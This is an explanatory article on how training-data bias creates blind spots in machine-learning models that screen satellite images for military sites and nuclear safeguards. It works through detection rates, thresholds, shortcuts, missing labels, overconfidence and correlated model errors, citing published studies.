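# Training-data bias in satellite-image AI for defence and treaty verification

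## How armed forces and inspectors use AI on satellite images

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and nuclear inspectors study satellite images to find out what other states are building, moving or hiding. Satellites now deliver more images than people can examine, so these organisations have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out the parts a person should look at. This AI is mostly machine learning, which is software that learns to recognise objects such as aircraft from thousands of example pictures. How well it recognises an object depends on what those pictures contained. A model trained on one type of missile launcher in one kind of landscape may miss a different launcher somewhere else, and analysts may not notice the error because the software is meant to save them from checking every image themselves.

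### From the satellite to the analyst's queue

Suppose an analyst is watching a region for mobile missile launchers, the heavy trucks that carry and fire missiles. Overnight, a model screens new images of the region. One image shows a new type of launcher at the edge of a snow-covered wood, but the model flags nothing, so the analyst moves on to the next region.

The American commercial satellite WorldView-3, listed among the sensors in *Toward Nuclear Disarmament* (Göttsche and Glaser, 2021), records a strip of ground 13.1 kilometres wide. At its black-and-white resolution, each pixel covers a patch of ground 31 centimetres across, so a square image of that width has about 42,000 pixels on each side, or nearly 1.8 billion in all. Software then corrects the geometry so that every pixel sits at its true place on the map, lines the image up with earlier ones, evens out the brightness, and screens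 for cloud, cloud shadow and snow. If the software masks the snowy edge of a wood as unusable, later analysis can miss objects there.

The software then cuts the image into square tiles, because most models accept only small pictures. Tiles of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would each cover a square of ground about 310 metres wide, and the image would yield nearly 1,800 of them. A launcher 15 metres long would span about 48 pixels.

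The model gives each tile a score, for example between 0 and 1, which is higher the more closely something in the tile resembles the launchers in the training examples. The score measures only resemblance, so a real launcher of an unfamiliar shape can score low. People often misread the score as the chance that a launcher is there. Tiles that score above a threshold go into the analyst's queue. If the threshold is 0.5 and the launcher in the snow scores 0.3, its tile goes to the archive.

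A lower threshold would catch more launchers but give analysts more tiles to check. A hundred such images make about 180,000 tiles. If one tile in a thousand passes the threshold, the analyst has 180 to check, which takes three hours at a minute each. If one in a hundred passes, checking takes thirty hours. The threshold therefore depends on how many analysts an organisation has as well as on how good its model is.

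When an analyst rejects a false alarm, the rejection is recorded. An organisation can use these records to calculate its model's precision, the share of flags that are correct. Missed detections leave no such record. To measure the detection rate, the share of launchers that the model flags, somebody has to search the tiles that the model rejected, which is the work the model was meant to save. An organisation can therefore know its model's precision quite exactly but have little more than a guess at its detection rate.

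How much a missed change matters depends on whether an analyst examines the image without an alert. Göttsche and Glaser describe a system for nuclear sites in which software raises an alert when it finds a change, and an analyst carries out a manual evaluation only after an alert. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024), in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification*, a report from the US Oak Ridge National Laboratory, also see a use for AI as a second assessment alongside the expert's own. A miss matters much less there because the expert looks at the image anyway, but AI used this way saves little time for the same reason.

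### Who uses the images

Debra Werner of SpaceNews reported in 2023 that NATO had no reconnaissance satellites of its own, bought commercial images, and was asking its members to pool money and satellite data in a shared "virtual constellation" named Aquila. Paul Bowman, a NATO intelligence official, told a conference that the alliance had experimented a good deal with AI to speed up analysis and had found the best tools very expensive. Pooling images also poses a technical difficulty, because a model trained on one supplier's images will have to analyse images from sensors that were not represented in its training data. Some NATO members have far larger resources. In the United States, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) produces geospatial intelligence (GEOINT) for the armed forces and the government, and it has run much of the image analysis in Project Maven, the Pentagon's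 best-known programme for finding objects in images with AI.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that the nuclear material and facilities states declare under their safeguards agreements stay in peaceful use. In 2024, according to its annual report, it had 1,388 facilities and other locations under safeguards and carried out 3,155 verification activities. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has its own inspectors, who work for the European Commission and check civil nuclear material inside the European Union. In 2025, the IAEA told its member states about a joint prototype data system with Euratom for the spent-fuel repository that Finland is building. Euratom's inspectors can enter the sites they are responsible for, so satellite images probably matter less to them.

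Wagman and Nicula-Golovei, in *The Evolution of Safeguards Technology*, list four routine uses of satellite images at the IAEA. Analysts check whether the information a state has supplied is accurate and complete, help to plan inspections, follow changes at known nuclear sites, and look for possible undeclared activity, which is nuclear work that a state should have reported but did not. Parada and colleagues explain that an analyst may compare the buildings in an image with the site layout the state declared, or search for new mines or construction. Vapour from a cooling tower, or steam discharged into nearby water, can help analysts estimate how much nuclear material a plant is using or producing.

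The IAEA acquired 1,768 commercial satellite images in 2023. Yearly totals collected by Parada and colleagues rose from 556 in 2017 to a peak of 1,951 in 2019, and stayed close to 1,800 from 2021 to 2023. With 1,367 facilities and locations under safeguards in 2023, that year's total comes to about 1.3 images for each, which a team of experts can review without automatic screening. The argument for automatic screening rests on the search for undeclared activity, which may cover a whole country, and on newer ways of buying images. The IAEA now streams images online and uses satellites that return to the same place often, and a count of acquired images may include little of this imagery.

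Satellite images matter most where inspectors cannot go. The IAEA had no access to North Korea's nuclear sites in 2024 and acknowledged that without access it could not confirm whether the facilities there were operating or what their purpose was. When Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the agency stopped its inspections, and its director general relied on commercial images to report on the damage (IAEA, 2025). In February 2026 the agency told Iran that images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan associated with highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2026). The images could not establish what the vehicles carried.

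### Optical and radar images

Optical satellites record the light and heat that come off the ground. Most sharp commercial images are of this type, and they need daylight and a clear sky. Landsat-1, which NASA launched in 1972, had pixels 80 metres across, too coarse to show an ordinary building. IKONOS-2 reached one metre in 1999. Göttsche and Glaser judge that further gains in resolution are no longer critical and that the larger change is now in revisit time, the interval before a satellite can photograph the same place again. By 2021, constellations of small satellites could photograph the whole planet daily, and intervals of a few hours were in prospect. A daily picture is enough to monitor a building site, but a launcher that stops in a clearing for two hours can come and go between pictures, leaving nothing in the images for a model to detect.

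A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends out radio pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. The image depends on the shape, roughness and material of surfaces and has no natural colour, so a model trained only on optical images is of little use on it. Radar also records the phase of the echo, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle when it returns. Analysts can measure very small ground movements by comparing the phase over many passes.

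Open Nuclear Network's *Usage of Synthetic Aperture Radar Data for Nuclear Fuel Cycle Monitoring* shows how radar can reveal uranium extraction that is hard to locate in an optical image. At West Mynkuduk in Kazakhstan, a mining company dissolves uranium underground and pumps the solution to the surface. This method, which now accounts for more than half of the world's uranium extraction, leaves no open pit or heaps of waste rock. An optical image showed some processing equipment and vehicle tracks but gave little idea of where the extraction was taking place. When the organisation combined 43 radar passes from July 2021 to July 2022, the disturbed ground stood out clearly.

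### Detectors, change detection and anomaly detection

The model in the launcher example is a detector, which searches for a category of object and needs labelled examples of that category. A label is an annotation, used in training, that records what an image contains. Labels are scarce for nuclear work. Parada and colleagues cite the sensitivity of the images, the small number of historical cases and the many routes a state could take to a weapon, and add that labelling takes expert knowledge and a lot of time. Sometimes there are hardly any examples to label. *Applying Safeguards to Floating Nuclear Power Plants via Commercial Satellite Imagery* examines a type of reactor of which only one, Russia's Akademik Lomonosov, was in operation. The study concludes that image analysis can support safeguards on such plants. A human analyst can do this work by reasoning about what a floating reactor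 needs, but a detector that requires hundreds of examples could not be trained to do it.

Change detection avoids some of this difficulty because it works without prior information about what a secret facility looks like. The software compares each pixel or object in an earlier image with its counterpart in a later one and measures the difference. But nearly everything changes between images, including snow, crops and shadows, and an analyst who received an alert for each change would soon switch the alerts off. Developers therefore train or tune the software to ignore ordinary change, so it will not report anything that resembles the ordinary change in their examples. It also misses a launcher that stood in the same place on both dates.

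In anomaly detection, the model learns what is normal for a place or a type of site and flags departures from it. It needs many pictures of normal life but none of weapons. It will raise false alarms over harmless oddities such as a fairground and miss anything suspicious that looks normal. Uranium enrichment plants are hard to detect this way because they have few outward signs. Open Nuclear Network notes that they are generally difficult to tell from other industrial buildings by remote sensing alone.

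### Two meanings of bias

Training-data bias is a systematic difference between the examples a model was trained on and the cases it is used on, which makes it worse at some cases than others. It can create a blind spot, which is a definable group of cases, such as a region, season, viewing angle or design, where the detection rate is much lower than average. A model that misses one launcher in ten at random, in every country and season, has a weakness but no blind spot. A blind spot may exist from the start, because the developers never had the right pictures, or it may appear later, when the conditions of use drift away from the conditions of training. Engineers call this drift distribution shift.

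Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found no agreed definition of bias among experts or governments. In what they call the neutral account, bias is any skew in how a system performs. A self-driving car that learned in London and drives best there is biased in this sense, even if the bias wrongs no one. In the value-laden account, bias is unfair treatment of groups of people. States that raise bias in talks on autonomous weapons mostly mean unfairness. Blanchard and Bruun therefore suggest that bias in military AI could mean "systemically skewed performance of a military AI system that leads to unjustifiably different behaviours" depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class.

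The launcher in the snow fits only the neutral account of bias, because its crew suffers no injustice when a model overlooks it. But the same shortage of examples can produce both kinds of bias at once. Blanchard and Bruun imagine a system that identifies buildings protected under the laws of war, whose developers took Western churches as typical of civilian buildings everywhere. The system would perform worse in some regions, and the people affected would belong largely to particular communities. Blanchard and Bruun also describe "transfer-context bias", a mismatch between a model's training and the environment where it is used, which is close to training-data bias in the performance sense. They say it could lead a system to mistake threats for harmless things.

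A model can be unfair even when its training data are accurate. If armed forces watched certain groups more closely in the past, the record of past targets will contain more of those groups, and a model trained on it will learn that pattern. More or better data of the same kind would not fix this. Uneven surveillance can also weaken detection, because the model will have few examples from places that nobody watched.

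Blind spots in satellite images fall into a handful of types.

| Blind spot | Example |
|---|---|
| Place | A model learned from air bases in deserts and now searches a tropical forest. |
| Season and weather | Every launcher in the training pictures stood on bare summer ground; the new one stands in snow. |
| Sensor and angle | The training pictures came from almost straight overhead; a different satellite takes its picture from far to one side. |
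| Rare or new designs | A reactor floats in a harbour, and all the reactors in the training pictures stood on land. |
| Concealment | Netting breaks up the outline of a vehicle that appeared uncovered in training. |
| Outdated labels | A label still marks a building as a warehouse years after its owner turned it into a missile workshop. |

Better training data can help a model recognise a vehicle under netting, because part of the vehicle or its outline is still visible, but a plant inside a mountain does not appear in the image at all, so failing to flag it is not strictly a missed detection. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, a day before inspectors were due to visit and the bombing began. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*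 (2026), though diplomats believed it was in the tunnels there. Digging can still leave traces on the surface. Near Iran's Natanz complex, Open Nuclear Network compared about 200 radar passes from each of two directions between 2014 and 2022 and found that the ground above new tunnel entrances had begun to shift faster in late 2020 and early 2021, when the excavation started.

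## Why a model misses what its training data lacks, and what a miss rate means

Suppose a model screens a million image tiles for missile sites, and ten of the tiles contain one site each. Eight of the sites resemble the model's training examples, and it detects such sites 95% of the time. The other two have a design or setting that was rare in the training images, and it detects such sites only 30% of the time. These numbers are invented, but we can use them to work out how many sites the model would miss, how much checking it would leave to analysts, and how much a search that finds nothing should reassure us. The gap between the two detection rates can have several causes.

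### Training lowers the average error

A model is a large set of adjustable numbers. Training software runs the model on a batch of labelled tiles and measures how far each score is from the label. It then changes every number slightly to lower the average error over the batch, and repeats this process many thousands of times. Each tile normally counts equally in the average, so a type of site that appears in few tiles has little influence on the result.

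If familiar sites make up 98% of the sites in the training images, the average miss rate is

(0.98 × 5%) + (0.02 × 70%) = 6.3%.

Raising the detection rate on unfamiliar sites from 30% to 95% would lower this average by 1.3 percentage points, the same amount as raising the rate on familiar sites from 95% to 96.3%. The second improvement is usually easier because the model has 49 times as many familiar examples to learn from.

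In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) simulated this kind of imbalance using tabular data instead of images. Two common groups made up 90% of the training data and two rare groups made up 10%, while the test data contained all four groups in equal numbers. The model's accuracy averaged about 66% across the groups but was about 31% on the group where it performed worst.

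*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that if a developer corrects the imbalance by moving away from the model with the lowest average error, at least one group must do worse. If some groups did better and none did worse, the new model's average error would be below the lowest possible, which is a contradiction. This holds for a fixed range of possible models, so a larger model or a sharper sensor could still improve every group at once. Counting rare examples more heavily doesn't always help either. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which this worked no better than ordinary training on most real datasets. One likely reason is that giving more weight to two pictures of a launcher in snow adds no information about how launchers look in snow.

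A model can miss every example of something absent from its training data. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (2024) reports an experiment on road vehicles in which a detector trained without tow trucks identified none of the tow trucks in a special test set. Another detector, trained without haze or fog, got 6 of 15 hazy images right. An unfamiliar type of object may therefore be harder for a model than a familiar object in unfamiliar weather, though these tests were far too small to establish this.

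### Changes between training and use

The developers of the model in the search might test it on sites in the same proportions as their training images, 98% familiar and 2% unfamiliar. They would measure a detection rate of

(0.98 × 95%) + (0.02 × 30%) = 93.7%.

In the area that analysts actually search, two sites in ten are unfamiliar, so the true rate is

(0.80 × 95%) + (0.20 × 30%) = 82%.

On average the model would miss 1.8 of the ten sites, nearly three times as many as the test result suggests, even though the model itself is unchanged. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) expresses overall error as the same kind of weighted sum, assuming that each group looks the same in training and in use and that only the groups' shares differ. This is the mildest form of distribution shift. An organisation that knew the detection rate for each group could correct for it by putting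 the right shares into the sum, but it could not detect the problem from the test-set average alone.

In other cases the images themselves change. *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (2024) creates two such shifts using European satellite images of ten types of land. For the first, the researchers trained a model on the western half of the area and tested it on the eastern half, where the same types of land can look different. For the second, they trained it on nine types and tested it on the tenth. Moving known missile launchers from desert to forest causes the first kind of shift, and building a new type of launcher causes the second.

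Geography alone can produce a performance gap. In *GEOBS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) define geographic bias as a systematic difference in performance between regions that goes beyond random fluctuation. They found it in both specialised models and foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks.

### Shortcuts

If every launcher in the training images stood on a concrete pad, a model could lower its error by recognising the pad and learning very little about launchers. This shortcut, as engineers call it, fails when a launcher is parked on grass. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a small neural network mathematically and shows that a simple misleading feature competes with the real one during training and eventually suppresses it. The misleading feature is certain to dominate when it accompanies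 the target in every example.

After an earthquake or a storm, damaged buildings usually stand next to other damaged buildings, so a model that assesses damage from satellite images can score well by judging a building's surroundings instead of the building itself. *Neighbourhood shortcuts in building damage assessment from very-high-resolution satellite imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that nine models with high overall scores each missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among mostly intact ones. A missile or artillery strike on a single building leaves this kind of isolated damage.

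To test whether isolated damage was simply harder to see, the researchers cut buildings out of their images and pasted them, with their pixels unchanged, onto vacant ground in other neighbourhoods. They tested seven of the models and left out floods, where the surrounding water is part of the definition of damage. The models classified damaged buildings as damaged in only 11% to 23% of cases after the buildings were moved to intact neighbourhoods, but classified intact buildings as damaged in 73% to 87% of cases after a move to badly damaged ones. Since the buildings themselves were unchanged, their surroundings must have changed the classification.

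Guo and colleagues also trained a model whose input images showed almost nothing except the building itself. Moving a building hardly changed this model's classifications, but it still missed 38% to 46% of isolated destroyed buildings, six to seven times its miss rate for destroyed buildings in destroyed neighbourhoods. They attributed the remaining misses to isolated damage being rare in the training data and looking different. A model may therefore still miss some kinds of damage after its developer removes a shortcut.

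A model can learn a shortcut from missing data in an image, as well as from things on the ground. In *Mitigating representation bias caused by missing pixels in methane plume detection*, Wąsala, Maasakkers and colleagues (2025) used satellite measurements of methane, which have gaps caused by cloud and water. Most of the training images with plumes had few gaps, while images without plumes had any number of them. One of their networks learned to associate gaps with the absence of a plume, and its detection rate was 32 percentage points lower in images with many gaps. The researchers then balanced the training data so that plumes were equally common no matter how much of an image was missing, and the difference shrank to 8 points with no loss of overall accuracy. They changed only how the training software sampled the images, so most of the original difference must have come from the training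 data.

### Missing and wrong labels

A model can also be trained wrongly on an image that contains the target if the labeller overlooked it. The training software treats an unlabelled launcher as background, so it counts a high score for that tile as an error. Overlooked objects are common even in well-known datasets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had people relabel four collections of street scenes and everyday photographs. The number of labelled objects rose by 40% in one collection and 60% in another, partly because the original labellers had deliberately skipped some areas or marked crowds as a single group. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or tightly packed. Expert reviewers still found 4% to 12% of visible objects missing from the new labels.

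The damage done by missing labels is less clear. In *Robust Tiny Object Detection in Aerial Images amidst Label Noise*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) randomly deleted labels from aerial images of very small objects. Even with 60% of the labels gone, the detector's accuracy score fell by less than two points. Wrong categories and badly placed boxes did far more harm, and a moderate level of error in the boxes cut the score nearly in half. But random deletion leaves a representative sample of every type of object, whereas the omissions that Penquitt and colleagues found were concentrated among objects that are hard to see. If labellers regularly overlook vehicles under netting, the model will have few correct examples of such vehicles and many in which they are treated as background.

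Labellers who overlook certain kinds of vehicle in the training images may also overlook them in the test images, and then nobody will count the model's misses. *SatlasPretrain* (2022), a large training set of satellite images, accepted training labels that covered at least 80% of the objects in 13 categories, including helipads and oil wells. This coverage was judged too low for the test set, so the missing labels were added there by hand.

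Anomaly detectors don't need labels, but they depend on their training images being normal. A common type learns to reconstruct normal images and raises an alert wherever its reconstruction is poor. If the training images include an undetected anomaly, the model may learn to reconstruct that too. *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight existing methods on photographs of industrial products. When 10% of the training images contained unmarked defects, the methods' scores for telling defective products from sound ones fell by between 0.5 and 6.5 points out of 100.

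Hidden sites would make up a far smaller share of a satellite archive, so they would hardly affect a model's average performance, but the model could miss the hidden sites themselves. Satellites photograph the same places repeatedly, so a secret plant finished before the archive began will appear in every picture of its valley. A model that learns from those pictures what is normal for the valley will learn that the plant is normal too. Factory photographs give little idea of how often this would happen, because each defect in them is different.

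### High confidence on unfamiliar images

Many models cannot be relied on to give an uncertain score to something they have never seen. A typical classifier divides 100% of its confidence among the categories it knows, with no category for "none of these". A model learns boundaries between familiar kinds of image during training, and an unfamiliar image may fall far from any boundary and so receive a confident answer.

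*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders on four collections of overhead images, with simulated cloud added at five levels. An encoder is the part of a model that turns an image into a numerical summary. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% at the third level and 15% at the fifth, where cloud covered the whole image. Some of that loss is unavoidable under thick cloud, but almost all the encoders also became overconfident, meaning that their confidence did not fall as much as their accuracy. Encoders trained on satellite images became more overconfident than those trained on ordinary photographs.

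Organisations often plan to send low-confidence cases to a person. Lehmann and colleagues found that this check did not catch the errors, because the models were confident when they were wrong. In a search for launchers, a confident miss is a launcher that the model gives a very low score. If the launcher at the edge of the snowy wood scored 0.02 instead of 0.3, an analyst who checked every borderline tile would not see it.

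### False alarms and the threshold

Almost all of the million tiles are empty, so even a very low false-alarm rate produces a long queue. If the model wrongly flags 0.1% of empty tiles, it raises about 1,000 false alarms and finds, on average, 8.2 of the ten sites. Its precision is

8.2 ÷ (8.2 + 1,000) = 0.8%.

This may still be acceptable. At a minute a tile, an analyst could check the queue in 17 hours, whereas checking all million tiles would take nearly 17,000 hours. But the analyst would have to stay alert through about 120 false alarms for every real site.

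The organisation could lower the threshold to find more of the unfamiliar sites, but it would also flag more empty tiles by mistake. How many more depends on how the scores are spread. The table assumes that the scores of empty tiles, familiar sites and unfamiliar sites each follow a bell curve of the same width, placed to match the rates already given.

| Threshold | Detection rate, familiar sites | Detection rate, unfamiliar sites | Average number of sites found, out of 10 | False alarms | Checking time |
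|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 30% | 8.2 | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| Medium | 99% | 59% | 9.1 | 10,000 | 167 hours |
| Low | almost 100% | 95% | 9.9 | 179,000 | 3,000 hours |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds about one more site for 150 hours of extra work, which an organisation might well accept if the site could hold nuclear missiles. To detect unfamiliar sites as reliably as familiar ones, it would have to accept nearly 180 times as many false alarms as it started with. Real scores will not follow these curves exactly, but the problem will remain to some degree wherever the model gives unfamiliar sites and empty ground similar scores, because no threshold can then reliably separate them.

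### What a clean search is worth

Inspectors often want to know how likely it is that a region contains a hidden site when a search has found nothing. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer. It needs the probability before the search (the prior, *p*) and the detection rate (*d*):

probability of a site after a clean search = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

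If 100 of 1,000 regions contain one hidden site each, the prior is 10%. A model with a 95% detection rate finds 95 of the sites and misses 5. If analysts correctly dismiss every false alarm, 905 regions are reported clean: the 900 empty ones and the 5 with a missed site. The chance that a clean region contains a site is therefore 5 in 905, or about 0.55%. If the detection rate is really 30%, the model misses 70 sites, and the chance is 70 in 970, or about 7.2%.

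If the true detection rate is 30%, a clean search is weak evidence because it lowers the probability only from 10% to 7.2%. An inspector who believed the rate was 95% would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of 13.

Often the inspector will not know which rate applies. If any hidden site has an 80% chance of being familiar and a 20% chance of being unfamiliar, the overall detection rate is 82%, and a search that finds nothing leaves about a 2% probability that a site exists. Any site the search missed has a 78% chance of being unfamiliar, because the model would have found most of the familiar ones. A second search should therefore concentrate on unfamiliar designs and settings, and running the same model over the same images again would add nothing. The 80% figure assumes that the state did not choose its design with the model in mind. A state that knew what the training images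 contained could build something else, and then the 30% rate would apply.

### How many test cases it takes

An organisation can estimate the miss rate by testing the model on known sites, but showing that the rate is low takes many sites. If a model misses a share *m* of cases, its chance of detecting *n* independent cases in a row is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. For a model that misses 5%, the chance of 59 detections in a row is 4.8%. A run of 59 without a miss therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 detections without a miss.

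If the model misses one case, the organisation would need 93 cases in total, with no further misses, to support the same claim of a miss rate below 5%. Even a good model will often fail the original test, since one with a true miss rate of 2% has only about a 30% chance of detecting all 59 cases.

The calculation applies separately to each blind spot the organisation wants to rule out. A random test set in which 2% of sites are unfamiliar would need about 2,950 sites to include 59 unfamiliar ones. If the organisation could find only ten unfamiliar sites and the model detected them all, the result would show only that the miss rate on such sites was below about 26%. For some targets, such as floating nuclear plants, the organisation could not find even ten. Fifty-nine pictures of one such plant, the Akademik Lomonosov, would not help much, because they would not be independent. A model that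 recognises the hull in one picture will probably recognise it in most of the others.

### Two models with the same gaps

A second model helps only if it detects sites that the first one misses. Suppose two models each miss 30% of sites. If their errors are independent, both miss the same site only 9% of the time (0.30 × 0.30). If they learned from the same images and have the same gaps, they may miss exactly the same sites, which would leave the joint miss rate at 30%.

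Models do not have to be copies of each other for this to happen. In the original search, each model would miss 5% of familiar sites and 70% of unfamiliar ones, or 18% overall. If the errors were independent across all sites, two such models would jointly miss 3.2%. But even if the errors are independent within each group, the joint miss rate is

(0.80 × 0.05 × 0.05) + (0.20 × 0.70 × 0.70) = 10%,

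which is three times as high. Nearly all of these joint misses are unfamiliar sites.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this effect by dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the rate that independent errors would produce. A result of 1 means the models fail together no more often than chance would predict, and the example above gives about 3. In experiments with credit and census records, the researchers trained groups of models either on the same records or on separate samples from the same source. Sharing records generally but not always led to more joint failures. The models' individual error rates were almost identical in the two arrangements, so a buyer comparing only accuracy would not have noticed the difference.

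On photographs of faces, Bommasani and colleagues found that models adapted from a shared foundation model failed together less often than models trained from scratch on the face data. They had expected the opposite, and suggest that the foundation model's much broader training kept the adapted models from learning the quirks of one small dataset.

The type of model also affects how many errors models share. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) trained several types on the same small set of everyday images. The errors of two convolutional networks, a type widely used for images, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of the other types. An organisation with no new images may therefore still benefit from adding a second model of a different type. Higher accuracy does not make errors more independent, at least in language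 models, where *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models shared more errors. If NATO members trained separate models on a pooled archive, cross-checking would probably protect them less than the number of models suggests. New images of the missing cases would help them more than another model trained on the old ones.

The 95%, the 30%, the share of unfamiliar sites and the 10% prior are all assumptions, and no calculation of this kind can supply the real rates. The formulas show what would follow if a model had a blind spot of a given size, but they cannot show that any model in use has one. An organisation can measure detection rates on sites it already knows about, but it cannot test a model on sites that nobody has found, and the known sites may well be easier to recognise.

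## Tests on public satellite images: where accuracy falls

Using civilian satellite images, which outsiders can obtain and use to check the answers, researchers have found that models are less accurate on cases unlike their training data. Most of these tests involve ordinary things such as houses, shopping malls and gas leaks, but the models learn in the same way as a model that searches for launchers.

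### Which places satellites photograph most

A model can learn only from images that somebody took and kept. In *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, Musienko, Jacquet and colleagues (2025) found that the major satellite constellations provide more optical images of some places than others.

Orbits explain part of this. Most imaging satellites circle the Earth from pole to pole, so their tracks converge at high latitudes and they pass more often over places far from the equator. Demand also matters, because operators mainly photograph what customers order. Musienko and colleagues found fewer archived images of less developed and less populated places. Their case studies of Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine suggest that wars and operators' business decisions also affect supply. *Characterizing the Spatial and Temporal Availability of Very High Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2018),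 an earlier survey of Google Earth and Bing Maps, found that sharp images were more available for the United States, Europe and India.

Large parts of equatorial Africa are permanently missing from the archive of Landsat 5, an American government satellite launched in 1984, because the data had no commercial buyers at the time. For this reason, *Chinese vs. World Bank Development Projects* (2025), a study of wealth in Africa, had to leave out all projects that started before 2002. An inspector who wants to know what stood at a site in 1990 may face the same problem.

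Coverage by free government radar satellites is uneven as well. One of the two satellites in the European Sentinel-1 system failed in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *Watching Trade from Space* (2026) measured how often each of several hundred ports had a usable radar image. Russian ports had one 87% of the time from 2016 to 2024, but only 68% of the time after the failure. For American and European ports, the figure was higher after the failure than over the whole period, because the system was still being built up in 2016.

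Commercial archives probably have the fewest images of places where nobody expected to find anything worth photographing, and a state that wants to hide a plant has good reason to choose such a place. A shortage of images does not by itself make a model miss anything.

### How developers narrow the choice further

Developers rarely train on a whole archive. Velazquez, Rodriguez López and colleagues (2025) describe in *EarthView* how they assembled a very large public training set. One part consists of one-metre images that customers of the satellite company Satellogic ordered in the second half of 2022. The researchers cut 3,758 captures with less than 30% cloud into almost three million patches. Another part consists of free images from the European Sentinel satellites. To avoid repetitive ocean, desert and forest, the researchers chose areas around the world's largest cities, along with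 the areas in the Satellogic images. Within each area they preferred squares with little cloud and varied ground.

These choices make sense for a general-purpose training set. The areas are 100 kilometres wide and include farmland and coast as well as city, and a million pictures of unbroken forest would add little to most models. But someone who adapted such a model to look for launchers in forest clearings would start with one trained on rather little forest.

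In *GeoMeld*, Hasan, Hossain and colleagues (2026) set out to correct the geographic imbalance. They describe existing archives as clearly biased towards North America and Europe. They drew about 2.5 million locations from many types of natural environment, with extra ones in Africa, South America and Asia. Their main optical images still had to be less than 10% cloud, and their one-metre aerial photographs came from a survey of the United States. A training set balanced by region can therefore still be unbalanced by weather or image sharpness.

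Labelled collections are harder to audit. Functional Map of the World (fMoW), one of the most widely used, has over a million images from more than 200 countries, according to *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024). The number of countries doesn't show how many images come from each. Two other popular collections, xView and DOTA, label individual objects such as vehicles and aircraft, which is closer to military work. Velazquez and colleagues note that neither permits commercial use. They also say the detailed location data in their own collection sets it apart from other public ones. Without locations, nobody can check whether a detector is less accurate in some regions than in others.

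### A test across years and regions

The best-known test of geographic gaps in accuracy uses the fMoW dataset and is part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift. Researchers were still using it in July 2026, for example in *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026). The model classifies each colour image by land or building use, with 62 categories such as shopping mall and road bridge. It trains on 76,863 images taken between 2002 and 2013 and is tested on 22,108 taken between 2016 and 2018. The researchers calculate accuracy separately for Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania and report the lowest of the five.

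A standard model scored 32.3% in its worst region, compared with under 2% for random guessing. A low score could simply mean that the test images were difficult. *WILDS* illustrates this problem with photographs of wheat, which grows more densely in some places. Densely packed ears are harder for any model to pick out. To check for this, the researchers trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the later years, and it scored 48.6% in the worst region on the same test. Because the test was the same, the difference of 16 percentage points must come from the training data.

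Those 16 points measure how much accuracy the model lost in its worst region because its training images were several years old. They are sometimes mistaken for the gap between Africa and the rest of the world. Another *WILDS* test isolates geography better. In it, a model estimates household wealth from satellite images of African countries that were absent from its training data. The correlation between estimated and actual wealth was 0.45 in towns or the countryside, whichever was worse, compared with 0.60 when training included images from the same countries.

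*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that accuracy in the fMoW test was generally lowest in Africa, which had the second-smallest number of training images. Oceania had even fewer, but accuracy there was generally higher. A likely explanation is that many buildings in Australia and New Zealand look like buildings in North America and Europe, so the model could apply what it had learned there. An organisation trying to predict blind spots should therefore consider how different a place looks from the training images, as well as how many images it has of that place.

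Three training methods designed to cope with such shifts scored between 30.0% and 31.7%, slightly below the standard model. *WILDS* selected datasets where accuracy fell a lot and left out others where it did not, so its results show that large losses happen but not how common they are.

### Buildings missing from maps

Classifying a picture of a known place is easier than finding something in open country. Making global building maps is more like an inspector's search for undeclared construction, because the software has to find each building first.

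In *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024) checked four open building maps in Tanzania and the Philippines: Google Open Buildings, Microsoft's building footprints, Overture Maps and OpenStreetMap. They tested whether real buildings had an equal chance of appearing on each map regardless of wealth, population density, building size and whether the area was urban or rural. The largest gap was between urban and rural areas. In Tanzania, OpenStreetMap and Overture were also particularly uneven by wealth and population density, but the pattern of bias differed across the maps and between the two countries. Finding little bias in a map of one country is therefore weak evidence that it will be unbiased in another. Not every omission comes from a model, because volunteers draw much of OpenStreetMap by hand.

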